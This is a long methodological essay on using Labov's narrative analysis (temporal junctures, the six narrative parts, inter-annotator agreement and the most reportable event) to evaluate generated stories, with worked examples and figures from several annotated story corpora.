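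Johnstone notes that Labov never returned to the procedure for finding the primary sequence. In 1997 Labov also stopped tabulating how far the free clauses could move, because the numbers could change whenever he revised a transcript. He kept the underlying idea, since *Ordinary events* still charts how long each clause holds true. A generated story needs no transcript, but the old method is still laborious, because twenty clauses have 380 possible moves. Swapping neighbouring clauses takes only nineteen tests and is enough to find the junctures. Trying a clause in distant positions is worth doing only when the writer seems to have delayed it on purpose.

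### Two passages about a shop

The following passages, made up for illustration, have the same characters and setting.

> Nora unlocked the shop at six and found the till drawer on the floor. She rang her brother, who still had a key, and he hung up on her. She drove to his flat and knocked. He opened the door with the cash bag in his hand.

> Every morning the shop smelled of floor polish and old coins. Nora would unlock the door, straighten the postcards and wait for the first bus. Her brother used to say that the till had a mind of its own. The key always felt heavier than it should. Some days she could almost hear the drawer sliding open in the dark, and nothing in the shop ever stayed quite where she had left it.

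The first passage has seven independent clauses, all of them bound. "Who still had a key" counts as part of the phone call clause. If Nora rings her brother before she finds the drawer, she must be calling about something else, so there is a juncture between those two clauses. Each of the other five neighbouring pairs also has a juncture.

Nothing happens in the second passage, although it reads like the opening of a story, with a person, a place, an absent brother and a hint of trouble with the till. "Would", "used to" and "could" introduce habits and possibilities, and the last clause is negative. "Smelled" and "felt" are in the simple past, but "every morning" and "always" show that they describe conditions that hold throughout.

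Swapping clauses without looking at the verbs would give the wrong result here. Having Nora straighten the postcards before she unlocks the door changes her routine, but it doesn't show a juncture in Labov's sense because the sentence describes no particular morning. The tester therefore has to set aside clauses about habits or possibilities, and negative clauses, before swapping any. Watahiki and colleagues count repeated actions as narrative clauses, but they first label the whole stretch of text as habitual. Anyone who uses their clause labels without that first step will wrongly pass the second passage.

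The passage may be a good opening for a longer story. The check is useful when the whole text continues this way, adding more smells and more things the brother used to say.

### What passes anyway

A plain chronicle easily passes the test of having a juncture. In Peterson and McCabe's book, a six-year-old describes a boat trip on which her brother jumped out of the boat and skied behind it. She adds that her family picked up a turtle by the road and that her cousins and uncle came too. The jump has to come before the skiing, so the account has a juncture. Peterson and McCabe call this pattern chronological, meaning that the child lists successive events without building them around a high point.

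Some texts pass the check even though they are hardly stories. Labov mentions recipes and descriptions of apartment layouts as "pseudo-narratives", in which people give other kinds of experience a narrative form. "I chopped two onions and fried them" has a temporal juncture. "She looked at the sky, then she looked at the sea" also has one, although the order fixed by "then" doesn't matter. According to Johnstone, David Herman argued in 2001 that temporal juncture is necessary but not sufficient for a reader to take a series of clauses as narrative, which makes it hard to draw a line between narration and description.

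A high count of event clauses is not a sign of quality either. The pointless story about the pig consists almost entirely of narrative clauses. In the Japanese interviews that Watahiki and colleagues labelled, which included both single events and habits, 48% of the clauses were narrative, 34% free and 17% restricted. These figures come from only sixteen interviews with people caring for relatives with dementia, so they are not a target for fiction, but they show that people telling stories about their lives spend much of the time on something other than the next event.

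A story can be clear without any junctures, even though Labov and Waletzky's definition of narrative requires them. They took a four-clause story, in which a drunk person attacks the speaker and a friend comes in and stops it, and rewrote it in reverse: the friend stopped the attack, she had just come in, the person was attacking the speaker, and he had had too much to drink. They found this version logical and acceptable but did not count it as narrative. The past perfect marks which events came first, so the clauses don't have to follow the order of events. A tester who relies only on swapping adjacent clauses would fail a story told this way.

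### Flashbacks

The difficulty seldom arises with speech, because people telling their own stories keep to the order in which they learned of the events. Labov based his no-flashback finding on a very large number of recorded stories. In one, Shambaugh doesn't know that his throat is cut until a man tells him, and the listener finds out at the same moment. Labov made up an alternative in which Shambaugh, lying on the floor, explains that the sailor "had pulled a knife and cut me". He had never come across a real example of such a flashback, though he allowed one might turn up.

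In *Ordinary events*, Labov calls the rule "ironclad" and extends it to a second-hand story. Ellen Laidlaw, a 69-year-old Scottish woman, told the linguist Ron Macaulay how her father had died. Her mother had left him sitting in the garden while she went shopping, and came back to find his chair empty. She saw him lying on the settee, hung up her coat, put away her shopping bag and made coffee. When she shook him to ask whether he wanted anything, he dropped to the floor. Laidlaw tells the story as her mother saw it and never goes back to say when he fell ill, came indoors or died, so the listener cannot work it out either.

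A verb in the past perfect doesn't necessarily mean a flashback. A hunter in the 1967 paper walks over to look for his dog and finds it holding down one of his own tame ducks, which "had got the strap off her leg". The duck escaped earlier, but the hunter mentions it when he discovers it. A nine-year-old boy in Peterson and McCabe's book comes closer to a real flashback. He starts with his family butchering a pig and cutting up the lard, then goes back to how his father shot it. Peterson and McCabe seldom found this order. Labov might have called the boy's opening an abstract, but it covers only what happened after the shooting, not the whole sequence. Calling the rule that stories follow the order of events "ironclad" may be a little strong, at least for children.

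Fiction has no such rule, so a flashback is not a fault in a generated story. The tester can check the order of events within the flashback separately, then note where it belongs in the order of the whole story. Peterson and McCabe cite a reasonable standard from the linguist Joseph Grimes, that a successful flashback leaves no doubt about where each episode fits. If a character's mother dies in the second paragraph and makes breakfast in the fourth, the reader should be able to tell whether the breakfast is a memory. When the prompt asks for a retired miner talking into a tape recorder, a flashback may make the speech less convincing, but the order of events can still be sound.

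## Assigning each clause to a part, and how far readers agree

Once the reversal check has separated clauses that report events from those that describe conditions, the tester gives each clause one of Labov's six labels. This takes more judgment than splitting the text, because the label depends on what the clause does in the whole story. Trained people working separately often label the same clause differently, so a tester needs to know which labels are reliable before basing a score on them.

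### Labov's labels and his own rules

A rule in Labov's 1997 essay equates complicating action with sequential clauses, the ones that can take part in a temporal juncture. This would make much of the labelling automatic, because a tester who had found the sequential clauses would only have to sort the rest.

Labov did not follow the rule that sequential clauses are complicating action when he labelled the story of the Norwegian sailor. He labelled clause (h), in which Shambaugh says he doesn't want to bother with the sailor, and clause (j), the warning not to move, as evaluation. Yet he had coded (h) as bound and (j) as restricted, and by his definitions both kinds of clause are sequential. Clause (a), in which Shambaugh sits drinking, is also sequential, but Labov labelled it orientation.

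Clauses (h) and (j) are hard to assign because they contain quoted speech. Saying something is an event, but people can talk about things that didn't happen, and Labov thought that storytellers mention such things to evaluate what did. Shambaugh's remark invites a comparison with a situation in which he would want to deal with the sailor, and the warning invites one with a situation in which he could safely move his head. Both clauses therefore report an event and evaluate it. "Go away" is also an order, but it contains no negative, and Labov left it as complicating action.

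Labov also hypothesized that a narrative clause is evaluative if it is in an irrealis mood (a verb form for something that did not happen or only might). Taken literally, the hypothesis applies to no clauses, because his definitions rule out irrealis verbs as the heads of narrative clauses. It makes sense only if the tester looks at the verbs inside quoted speech.

Clause (j) has three possible labels. It is complicating action by definition and evaluation in Labov's table, but later in the essay Labov decides that (j) and (k) are the story's resolution. The table marks (k) as complicating action, which does not conflict with this, since a resolution consists of complicating actions that follow the most reportable event.

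The simplest repair is to let a clause have evaluation as a second label. The tester can write the part in one column and use a second column to mark any clause that also evaluates something. Clause (h) then becomes complicating action with evaluation, and (j) becomes resolution with evaluation. A clause that only evaluates, such as "it was terrible", has evaluation in the first column. This departs from Labov's table, but it fits his view that evaluation can appear anywhere in a story.

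### Rules for the six labels

The rules below combine Labov's definitions with decisions that later researchers had to make when they labelled large numbers of stories.

| Label | Use it for | Don't use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | An opening clause that sums up what happens | A title, or a general remark about life |
| Orientation | Time, place, people, and what they were already doing | A reaction to something that has just happened |
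| Complicating action | The next event, up to and including the most reportable one | Habits, possibilities and things that didn't happen |
| Evaluation | A clause whose only job is to show what events mean to someone | An event that also carries a comment (use the second column) |
| Resolution | An event after the most reportable one | A remark made from outside the time of the story |
| Coda | A closing clause that takes the reader out of the time of the events | One more event, even a late one |

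It helps to label the events first. Li, Cardier and colleagues (2017), in *Annotating High-Level Structures of Short Stories and Personal Anecdotes*, told their labellers to read the whole story and find the most reportable event before labelling anything. The labellers then identified the complicating actions that led to it and the resolution, and assigned the remaining labels last. Labellers need to know the most reportable event to separate complicating action from resolution, because both are sequences of events.

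Tense often helps distinguish a resolution from a coda. In *Ordinary events*, Labov labels the last three clauses of Ellen Laidlaw's story as the resolution, an evaluation of the resolution, and a coda. The coda uses the present perfect with "since", which connects her father's death with the time of telling. Watahiki and colleagues suggest a more general version of this test, in which a coda moves the time under discussion forward to the moment of speaking. They also note that the test fails for "And that was that", which is a coda in the simple past. As an alternative, they suggest asking whether the narrator has stepped outside the time of the story.

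The story about Nora's shop stops when her brother opens the door with the cash bag in his hand. If the next sentence were "He gave it back", that would be resolution. "She still does the banking herself" would be a coda. "He moved to Leeds in the spring" is harder to place, because it reports an event but the trouble is long over. Li and colleagues have a separate label, aftermath, for events that come after a long gap and show the lasting effects. They treat aftermath as the counterpart of Labov's coda, but by Labov's own definitions it is closer to resolution, since it reports another event after the central one. A tester who keeps to six labels can call it resolution and do the same for the replaced fender in the story about the car in the snow.

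A person may keep talking after a coda. Researchers who worked with the Japanese interviews told Watahiki and colleagues that people describing hardship often reached a resolution or coda and then went back to earlier struggles.

People rarely set a scene in neutral words, so orientation can be hard to tell from evaluation. Swanson, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Narrative Clause Types in Personal Stories*, labelled stories from blogs and disagreed a great deal in their first round, partly over phrases such as "the gigantic tree outside my window". "Gigantic" may describe the tree or show how the writer felt about it. The researchers decided that opinionated scene-setting was usually orientation. For example, one blogger starts a story about being arrested by the traffic police by saying that the last month has been hectic, which they labelled orientation. When an officer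 later notices that the blogger's visa has expired, the blogger's "Damn!" is evaluation.

A workable rule is that a clause is orientation if it doesn't respond to something that has happened in the story, however strong its adjectives are. The tester can mark any opinion it expresses in the second column. The tester can also use that column for a clause like the one in which the police decide to let the blogger off a bribe, which Swanson and colleagues labelled evaluation, though a decision is also an event.

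Some descriptions fit neither label well. Another blogger looks for the sign for a highway, sees it and reports which two towns it points to. This detail matters only at that moment, so it isn't background to the whole story, but it isn't a reaction either. Swanson and colleagues called such clauses "local context" and found 115 of them in 1,602 clauses. They counted these as orientation when they reduced their labels to fit Labov's categories. A tester of fiction will probably need the same rule often, since fiction writers like to describe a room or a face in the middle of a scene.

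Li and colleagues let their labellers call a title an abstract. One of their stories opens by saying that a hedgehog saved the writer's life at college, which is a good abstract because it gives away the outcome. Some titles, such as "The Night My Brother Robbed the Shop", also sum up a story, but others, such as "The Lighthouse Keeper", only name a character. It is better to record titles separately, because otherwise a model that titles every story will always get credit for an abstract.

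Watahiki and colleagues allow an abstract to preview either the content of the story or its point. In their sample story, adapted from a real interview, the speaker begins by saying that having time to oneself is most fulfilling, then describes a train trip to a mountain town. They label the opening remark an abstract, but it isn't one under Labov's 1997 definition because it reports none of the events. Labov's stricter definition is more useful for generated stories, because a general remark about life is easy to write and could introduce almost any plot.

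Some clauses and sentences fit more than one part of the model. Swanson and colleagues quote a long sentence that contains orientation, action and evaluation. Its writer leaves home at 6:45 in the morning, flies for two hours, takes a taxi to Seattle, drives for seven hours to Whistler and says how this felt. Li and colleagues, who labelled whole sentences, had the same difficulty with the hedgehog story. One sentence begins with the writer cycling home one night, which is orientation, and ends with the writer braking for the hedgehog. They told labellers to choose the focus of the sentence, which was the braking, so they classed it as complicating action. Splitting a text into clauses avoids some of these cases, and in the rest the labeller can use the main verb to fill in the first column.

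Sometimes a clause implies an event that its main verb doesn't state. "We were at the convention center in about 10 minutes" describes a state, but the reader has to infer that the people travelled there. Swanson and colleagues counted such clauses as action, which seems right when the next event depends on the implied one.

### How to measure agreement

Counting how often two labellers agree overstates their agreement when a label is rare. Suppose two people look for codas in a story of 20 clauses, and each marks two clauses, with one in common. They agree on 90% of the clauses, because they both marked one and both left 17 unmarked, even though they agree on only one coda.

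Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, each person marks 10% of the clauses. If they placed their marks at random, both would mark a given clause 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and both would leave it unmarked 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

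Now suppose the same two people look for complicating action. Each marks ten clauses, and they have nine in common. They again agree about 18 of the 20 clauses, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but starts from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from everyone's pooled labels. For the codas, observed disagreement is 0.10 and expected disagreement is about 0.185, so alpha is 0.46. Alpha can be used with any number of labellers, even when some labels are missing. The original kappa compares two people, but Fleiss's version handles three or more.

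The same effect appears in real data. In *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav (2022) reanalysed news sentences that labellers had marked for complication, resolution and success. Raw agreement was 92.8% for success and 89.6% for complication. But complication is about three times as common, and after correction for chance, agreement was higher for complication than for success.

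### Five sets of labelled stories

Several groups of researchers have labelled stories with Labov's parts or similar ones. The earliest set in the table below is from *Towards Automatic Detection of Narrative Structure*, in which Ouyang and McKeown (2014) used all six parts and based their work on Labov's latest version of the model. According to Levi and colleagues, the set contains 20 spoken stories that Labov had collected.

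| Source | Texts | Size | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and McKeown | Spoken stories collected by Labov | 20 stories | Labov's six | – |
| Swanson and colleagues | Personal stories from blogs | 50 stories, 1,602 clauses | Action, orientation, evaluation, not story | 0.63 |
| Li and colleagues | Stories and anecdotes, mostly from Quora and Reddit | 360 stories, about 18 sentences each | Ten | 0.39–0.42 |
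| *Exploring aspects of similarity between spoken personal narratives* | Spoken stories about careers | 594 stories, 10,296 clauses | Action, orientation, evaluation, not story | 0.31 |
| Watahiki and colleagues | Japanese interviews with family carers | 16 interviews, 965 clauses | Labov's six | 0.45 |

The number of labels, the kind of story and the labellers' training all affect these numbers, so they can't be used to rank the schemes. After several rounds of revising their guidelines, Swanson and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.58 with seven labels, which rose to 0.63 when they merged the seven into four. They thought that making fine distinctions had helped the labellers agree on the broad ones. That may be true, but the rise doesn't prove it, because merging labels removes some disagreements anyway.

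Li and colleagues had a harder task. They combined Labov's parts with the German writer Gustav Freytag's account of how tension rises and falls in a play. They required a complicating action to raise the tension and help cause the most reportable event (MRE), which had its own label. They also added four labels that Labov did not have: aftermath; direct comment, for remarks to the audience such as "You're not going to believe this"; minor resolution, which eases the tension before the MRE; and "return of MRE," which brings the MRE back in a new form.

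They illustrate the last two with a joke. A Spanish captain asks for his red shirt before a battle and wins, which is the minor resolution. He then explains that his men would not have seen his blood on red cloth, and this explanation is the most reportable event. When a soldier reports another 20 enemy ships, the captain asks for his yellow pants, which is the return. Twists like this are hard to fit into Labov's six labels because the story builds up again after it seems to have ended.

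Li and colleagues' two main labellers had no background in linguistics or literature and practised on three batches of 25 stories over five weeks. Both then labelled 71 stories, and one of the researchers labelled a smaller number. Agreement between pairs of labellers ranged from 0.39 to 0.42, and was highest for orientation, complicating action and the most reportable event. Labellers confused the abstract with the orientation at the beginning of stories, and the resolution, evaluation and aftermath with one another at the end. When the researchers merged those last three labels and dropped two rare ones, agreement rose to between 0.44 and 0.49. They had also rejected texts that had no most reportable event or were mostly reflection, so their labellers did not work on the shapeless stories that a test of generated fiction most needs to catch.

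For *Exploring aspects of similarity between spoken personal narratives*, three paid online workers labelled the clauses in each story. The paper has no agreement coefficient, but we can estimate one from the published counts. All three workers agreed on 3,495 of the 10,296 clauses, and exactly two agreed on another 5,739. When two of three people agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so observed agreement is (3,495 + 5,739 / 3) / 10,296, or 0.53. The final labels were 40.0% evaluation, 29.7% orientation, 26.7% action and 3.6% not story. Squaring these shares and adding them gives a chance agreement of 0.32. Kappa is then about 0.30, close to the 0.31 that Watahiki and colleagues calculated from the released data.

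This agreement is low, even though at least two of the three workers agreed on 90% of the clauses and a majority vote could therefore settle most labels. If the workers had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, two or more would still have agreed on about 74%. A majority among three people is weak evidence when there are only three common labels.

### The Japanese interviews

Watahiki and colleagues published the most detailed figures for Labov's own six labels. Their 965 clauses come from passages in which people caring for relatives with dementia talked about happiness, hardship and the challenges they faced. The carers spoke 847 of the clauses and the interviewers 118. Three postdoctoral researchers in philosophy and psychology labelled the carers' accounts. A majority vote decided each label, and the researchers discussed any clause on which all three disagreed. The three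 had also co-written the paper and worked through four versions of the guidelines, so people who had only the written guidelines might well agree less.

How far readers agreed depended heavily on the task. Kappa was high, at 0.80, for splitting the text, but two random divisions with the same number of breaks scored 0.30 on the same measure, so zero is not quite the right baseline. Kappa was only about 0.17 for deciding where each narrative began and ended. Alpha was about 0.40 for classifying clauses as narrative, free or restricted, and 0.45 for assigning them to the six parts.

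Readers agreed poorly on where narratives began and ended. Mistakes about where a narrative started also led to errors in the labels inside it, so the researchers agreed on the boundaries by discussion before labelling the clauses. The 0.45 therefore measures agreement among people who already knew which clauses belonged to which narrative. Someone testing generated stories has the same advantage, because the story usually takes up the whole reply, and any remarks to the user before or after it can be removed first.

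Watahiki and colleagues describe 0.45 as slightly higher than earlier work, but they were comparing it with the 0.31 they had calculated for the career stories. Swanson and colleagues had a higher figure with fewer labels. Researchers also describe similar figures differently. Li and colleagues call 0.39 to 0.42 "fair", while Watahiki and colleagues call 0.41 "moderate".

The next table gives the number of clauses with each label and the label's exact-match rate. This rate is the number of clauses that all three labellers gave the label, divided by the number that at least one labeller did.

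| Label | Clauses | Share of labelled clauses | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicating action | 172 | 43% | 0.45 |
| Orientation | 134 | 34% | 0.30 |
| Evaluation | 42 | 11% | 0.11 |
| Coda | 18 | 5% | 0.08 |
| Abstract | 17 | 4% | 0.13 |
| Resolution | 16 | 4% | 0.10 |

This measure is strict. If two labellers call a clause a coda and the third calls it resolution, the clause counts as a failure for both labels. Even so, agreement was much higher for complicating action than for the other parts. When at least one labeller called a clause a coda, all three agreed less than one time in ten.

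Watahiki and colleagues suggest that the low rates may come from both the rarity of some labels and real ambiguity. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because free clauses had an exact-match rate of only 0.15 even though there were 139 of them, more than there were orientation clauses. Narrative clauses had the highest rate, 0.52, so readers agreed much more often on which clauses report events than on what the other clauses are for.

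The researchers also think that identifying a clause's type may help labellers agree on its part. They offer this as a hypothesis, because nobody labelled the parts without also labelling the clause types. If they are right, the reversal check is useful even to a tester who cares only about the six parts.

### What people leave out

The Japanese counts also show that ordinary people often tell a story without all six parts. The researchers labelled 33 narratives, 17 about single events and 16 about habits. There were only 17 abstract clauses, so at least 16 narratives had no abstract. By the same reasoning, at least 15 had no coda and at least 17 had no resolution.

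The missing resolutions are more surprising than the missing abstracts and codas, but this may be because these people were still caring for someone with dementia and nearly half of the accounts described a routine. Pelclová's students, who wrote about a single afternoon and evening, always included a resolution, although they too often left out the abstract and the coda. So a missing resolution is a more reasonable complaint about a generated story than a missing abstract or coda, at least if the prompt asked for one past event.

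There is no normal amount of evaluation to compare a model's stories with. Evaluation made up 11% of the labelled clauses in the Japanese interviews, 40% in the career stories and 44% in the blogs. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in the labelling rules. Watahiki and colleagues counted evaluation only when the narrator stopped the story to comment on it. They would not count "I tried not to cry, but I couldn't help it", because the feeling is part of the action. The other two groups of researchers counted emotional reactions more freely.

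The kind of story may also affect how common each part is. Ouyang and McKeown found that complicating action was the most common of the six parts in the stories Labov collected. In the blogs and the career stories, evaluation was the most common. A tester therefore can't take a target from any of these studies, and has to label a set of human stories by the same rules as the generated ones.

### Labelling clauses and judging whole stories

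Agreement can be very different when people judge a story as a whole. For *Perceptions of Factors Associated With Inclusive Work and Learning Environments* (2018), Aysola, Barg and colleagues collected 315 written accounts from staff and students in a university health system about times they or others had felt included or excluded. The researchers used Labov and Waletzky's model to code each account for an introduction, a presenting problem, complicating factors, a resolution, a moral or meaning, and the people involved. They developed their codebook on 30 accounts. Three research assistants then coded the other 285, including 33 that all three read. Mean kappa on those 33 was 0.93, ranging from 0.76 to 1.00.

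Part of the gap between 0.93 and 0.45 arises because judging whether a whole story has a part ignores disagreements about exactly where that part begins. If one person labels the second-last clause as the resolution and another chooses the clause before it, they disagree about two clauses but agree that the story has a resolution.

The health-care accounts were also much easier to judge. The median answer to the main question was 377 characters, or perhaps 60 to 70 words, which leaves little room for confusion. "Complicating factors" is also a looser category than a clause that reports the next event. Aysola and colleagues did not label the same accounts clause by clause, so their study can't show how much of the difference comes from judging whole stories and how much from the texts and the codes.

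High agreement is also less useful if the question is too easy. Under a standard as generous as Pelclová's, two readers could agree perfectly that almost every story has evaluation without learning which ones have a point. Clause labels make unsupported judgments harder, because a labeller who says that a story has evaluation must be able to show where it is. It therefore makes sense to judge the whole story, using the clauses as evidence. For the story about Nora, readers would decide whether anything shows why her brother's theft matters to her, and identify the clauses that show it.

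Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav's study suggests a way to check the answers. It measured agreement separately on whether a news sentence contained any of the three plot elements and on which ones it contained. Average kappa was 0.70 for the first question and 0.83 for the second, which was calculated only on sentences where labellers had agreed about the first. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the sentences they had already disagreed about were left out. But the method still shows where the disagreement arises. A tester can likewise find out first whether two readers agree that a story has a resolution, and then whether they chose the same clauses.

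The two readers have to label the clauses separately and compare their labels before discussing them, because discussion can hide how much they originally disagreed. The tester should also calculate agreement for each label, since overall agreement may be acceptable because everyone recognises complicating action, even when the labels for the ending are close to guesswork. If a model seems to write more codas than people do, readers would need to agree on codas much more than they did in the Japanese study to support that result.

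Occasional labelling slips tend to make differences between human and generated stories harder to detect, and labelling more stories can help. More stories will not correct a reader's consistent habits, which can bias the comparison. Suppose one reader calls every thoughtful last line a coda and another calls it evaluation. If the first reader labels all the generated stories, the difference between the readers will look like a difference between machines and people. Each reader should therefore label a mixture of human and generated stories without knowing which are which.

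## Finding the central event and the causes that lead to it

Readers look for a story's most reportable event before they label any of its parts, and this search also tests the story. If careful readers can't name such an event, the story probably isn't about anything in particular. If they can name one but can't say what led to it, the story may have a plot hole.

### What makes an event reportable

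People telling a story talk for longer than usual, so something in the story has to justify the time. Labov first argued that interesting events justified it, but there is no absolute standard of interest. In his 1997 essay he took a more precise idea from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who studied how people take turns in conversation. Speakers normally can't control who will talk two or three turns later, but someone who starts a story claims the right to resume after every interruption until it ends. Labov defined a reportable event as one that justifies this claim.

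Labov thought that death, sex and moral indignation are almost always reportable, but that otherwise reportability depends a great deal on the setting. In *Ordinary events*, he remarks that almost anything may be reportable at a family dinner, but very little before a committee of Congress. Even news of a death can come at the wrong time. His example is Macbeth, who hears that his wife is dead when he has a battle to fight and answers that there should have been a better moment for the news.

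A chatbot doesn't need to claim the floor, because the user has already asked for a story. But Labov also thought that people can rank the events within a single story with some confidence, and a tester can use this part of the idea. In Harold Shambaugh's story, the most reportable event is the sailor cutting Shambaugh's throat.

The most reportable event is supposed to be both the rarest in the story and the one that affects people most, but sometimes no single event is both. In "Where Should I Begin?", a chapter of *Telling stories* (Schiffrin, De Fina and Nylund, 2010), Labov analyses a family story about two best friends, Frank and Ray, who stopped speaking after Ray's dog bit one of Frank's daughters. Years later Frank died suddenly while Ray was in surgery. When Ray woke up, he told his wife he had dreamed that Frank came to him and said to let bygones be bygones, and she told him that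 Frank had died that day. Frank's death surely had the greatest effect on his family, but the dream is much rarer. Labov first chose the moment when Ray's wife broke the news, which is where most listeners drew in their breath. In a simpler outline of the story, he chose the dream instead. Since Labov gave two answers for one story, two readers of a generated story will sometimes choose different events too.

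### Why a reportable event is hard to believe

Labov claimed that credibility falls as reportability rises, and he called this the Reportability Paradox. His reasoning fits rare events better than events with large effects. For example, the death of Ellen Laidlaw's sick father had a terrible effect on her mother, but it is easy to believe that a sick man died.

A teller can make a rare event easier to believe by showing what led to it. *Modeling Reportable Events as Turning Points in Narrative* (Ouyang and McKeown, 2015) quotes a Reddit story in which the narrator is driving on a motorway when their father suddenly grabs them by the throat from the back seat. The narrator has already mentioned that the father has epilepsy and sometimes grabs people during a fit. This background makes an otherwise baffling attack believable, though still frightening.

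Labov's idea of credibility can be adapted to invented stories by judging whether events are plausible within the story. Even an ordinary event, such as eating a cheeseburger, can be implausible if the character is a vegetarian.

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tested whether language models register contradictions in a story. The researchers placed the same sentence in a coherent and an incoherent version of a story and measured the probability each model assigned to it. Every model gave the sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version. But low probability alone can't show that an event is implausible, because a reportable event should be unlikely too. Readers still have to judge whether the story has prepared for the event.

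### Working backwards from the event

Labov proposed that a narrator builds a story by starting from its most reportable event:

1. Choose the most reportable event.
2. Ask "How did that happen?" and find an earlier event that caused it.
3. Ask the same question about the earlier event, and keep going back.
4. Stop at behaviour that needs no explanation, which becomes the orientation.

The narrator can stop tracing causes when the only sensible answer to "why?" is that people always do this kind of thing. For example, Laidlaw's mother put her husband in a garden chair because it was a fine afternoon, and a listener would feel foolish asking for a further reason.

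In 2010 Labov added that the causal chain often starts with an event that has no obvious cause, which he called the initiating event. In Jacob Schissel's story, the family is sitting in mourning when his brother happens to see a rat in the yard. The mourning is the ordinary situation, and seeing the rat is the initiating event. A story can therefore begin with something unexplained, as long as the later events follow from it.

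How far back to go is partly a matter of judgment. Labov observed that a longer history may make the central event more credible but also less surprising. If Schissel had begun with years of arguments between the brothers, the knife would have been easier to believe and less of a shock.

In *Narrative pre-construction* (2006), Labov described working backwards as a cognitive process that comes before the telling. But he had acknowledged in 1997 that he had no direct evidence of the steps, and that his view of narrative as a theory of causes, which he derived from his definitions of reportability and credibility, "does not rest upon observation". The process is therefore a hypothesis about how people prepare stories, and there is even less reason to assume that a language model prepares them this way. Readers can still trace the causes in a finished text, however its writer arrived at them.

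### Who was to blame in Buenos Aires

Labov applied the procedure to Shambaugh's story twice, with slightly different results.

| Question | Answer in 1997 | Answer in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the central event? | The sailor cut Shambaugh's throat | The sailor cut Shambaugh's throat |
| How did that happen? | Shambaugh had turned his back on him | Shambaugh had refused to listen to his complaint |
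| How did that happen? | Shambaugh had rejected a baseless complaint, and there was nothing more to say | The sailor had come over and complained |
| How did that happen? | The sailor had come over to complain, for no known reason | – |
| Where does the chain stop? | Shambaugh and his shipmates were sitting at a table drinking | Everyone at the table was a shipmate |

The two chains differ over whether Shambaugh turned his back. In the story he turns around before he shoves the sailor, but he never says that he turned away again. Labov inferred that he did from their conversation afterwards, in which Shambaugh said the experience had taught him to stand up and hit anyone he shoved, because he didn't like having an angry man behind him. Labov also noted that storytellers often say "turn around" to make a scene more active, without describing an actual movement. In 2010 he left out the step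 where Shambaugh turns his back. Both chains are reasonable, but the earlier one depends on information that isn't in the story.

Both also accept Shambaugh's view that the complaint made no sense. Labov thought of another possibility after interviewing Joe Dignall, a young man from Liverpool. Dignall explained that men often left their girlfriends sitting with friends while they stood and talked at the bar. A stranger might start chatting to one of the women and buy her drinks. When her boyfriend came over to object, the stranger, who didn't know she had one, would tell him to push off and soon have to run or fight.

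Perhaps something similar happened in Buenos Aires. A woman who had come in with the Norwegian might have joined Shambaugh's group, or sat at the next table and accepted drinks from them. The Norwegian would have had a real grievance, and Shambaugh would have dismissed it without finding out what it was. The cutting would still be the central event, but the story would have to start earlier, and Shambaugh would look less like a reasonable man attacked by a lunatic. This is conjecture, since Dignall was describing another city and Shambaugh said that everyone at his table was a shipmate. But it shows how an apparently factual orientation can shift the blame.

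The same is true of the made-up story about Nora, which opens with the till drawer on the floor, so her brother looks like a thief. If it had opened a week earlier, when Nora refused to pay him his share of the shop, he might look like a man collecting a debt. Readers checking a generated story should therefore trace the explanation the story gives, even if they can imagine a fairer one. Labov found that Shambaugh's story had as much impact on people who thought him insensitive as on those who took his side.

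### Why the resolution had to wait

Labov later wrote that his 1967 paper with Waletzky had no precise way to distinguish the resolution from the last complicating action. In 1997 he used the most reportable event as the dividing line, counting only the complicating actions after it as resolution.

Shambaugh's story is a difficult case because it ends with a man telling Shambaugh that his throat is cut. The man's words only report something that has already happened, though they sound like the central event. Labov therefore decided that they were the resolution. He also asked several audiences, who generally agreed that the story felt finished at that point.

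By this definition, a resolution can leave the problem unsolved. If Shambaugh's friends had carried him outside and failed to find a doctor, that would also be resolution, even though he would still be in danger. In *Ordinary events*, Labov wrote that he was not yet sure whether a particular kind of event marks the end of a narrative.

*M-SENSE* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2023) uses a narrower definition of resolution, which must release the story's tension and usually comes after the most reportable event, also called the climax. Three people marked the climax and the resolution in 2,382 personal stories from Reddit. The paper then tested the guess that the last sentence is the resolution, using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of marked sentences they find. The last-sentence guess scored 0.147, hardly better than random guessing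 at 0.143, so a tester who assumes that the end of a text is its resolution will often be wrong.

### Checking a generated story

Two readers should read the whole story separately and finish the sentence "This is about the time when …". Li and colleagues similarly told their labellers that the most reportable event had to come at the highest point of tension and be the one event a person would mention if they could mention only one. Li and colleagues also required the story to state the event explicitly. A tester should drop that condition, because it would rule out the cutting of Shambaugh's throat.

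The readers should also agree beforehand on how large an event can be. They can use a rule from the instructions in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which ask for several main events per story. Under this rule, small actions count as one event if together they make up a single development, and the event's causes and consequences are left out unless they are a necessary part of it. For example, "Her brother robbed the shop" is about the right size, while "Her brother picked up the bag" is too small and "Nora's family fell apart" is too large.

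After naming the event, each reader marks the clauses that report it or reveal it. One reader might say that Nora's brother robbed the shop and another that she caught him with the cash bag. They agree about the event, because the bag is how Nora discovers the robbery. If they name unrelated events, each should give a second choice. Two readers who choose the same pair in opposite orders have probably found a story with two strong events rather than none. Readers should also be able to say that no event stands out, as Vijayaraghavan and Roy's labellers were.

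People can identify the central event fairly reliably. Two readers marked the sentences that described or referred to the most reportable event in 100 of Ouyang and McKeown's stories, with a kappa of 0.73. For the climax in Vijayaraghavan and Roy's stories, kappa was 0.65. But people had chosen to tell these stories, and Ouyang and McKeown's answered questions such as what was the creepiest thing that had ever happened to someone, so agreement may well be lower on generated stories. Readers can practise on Ouyang's *Reddit Personal Narratives*, a public collection in which some of the stories have these sentences marked.

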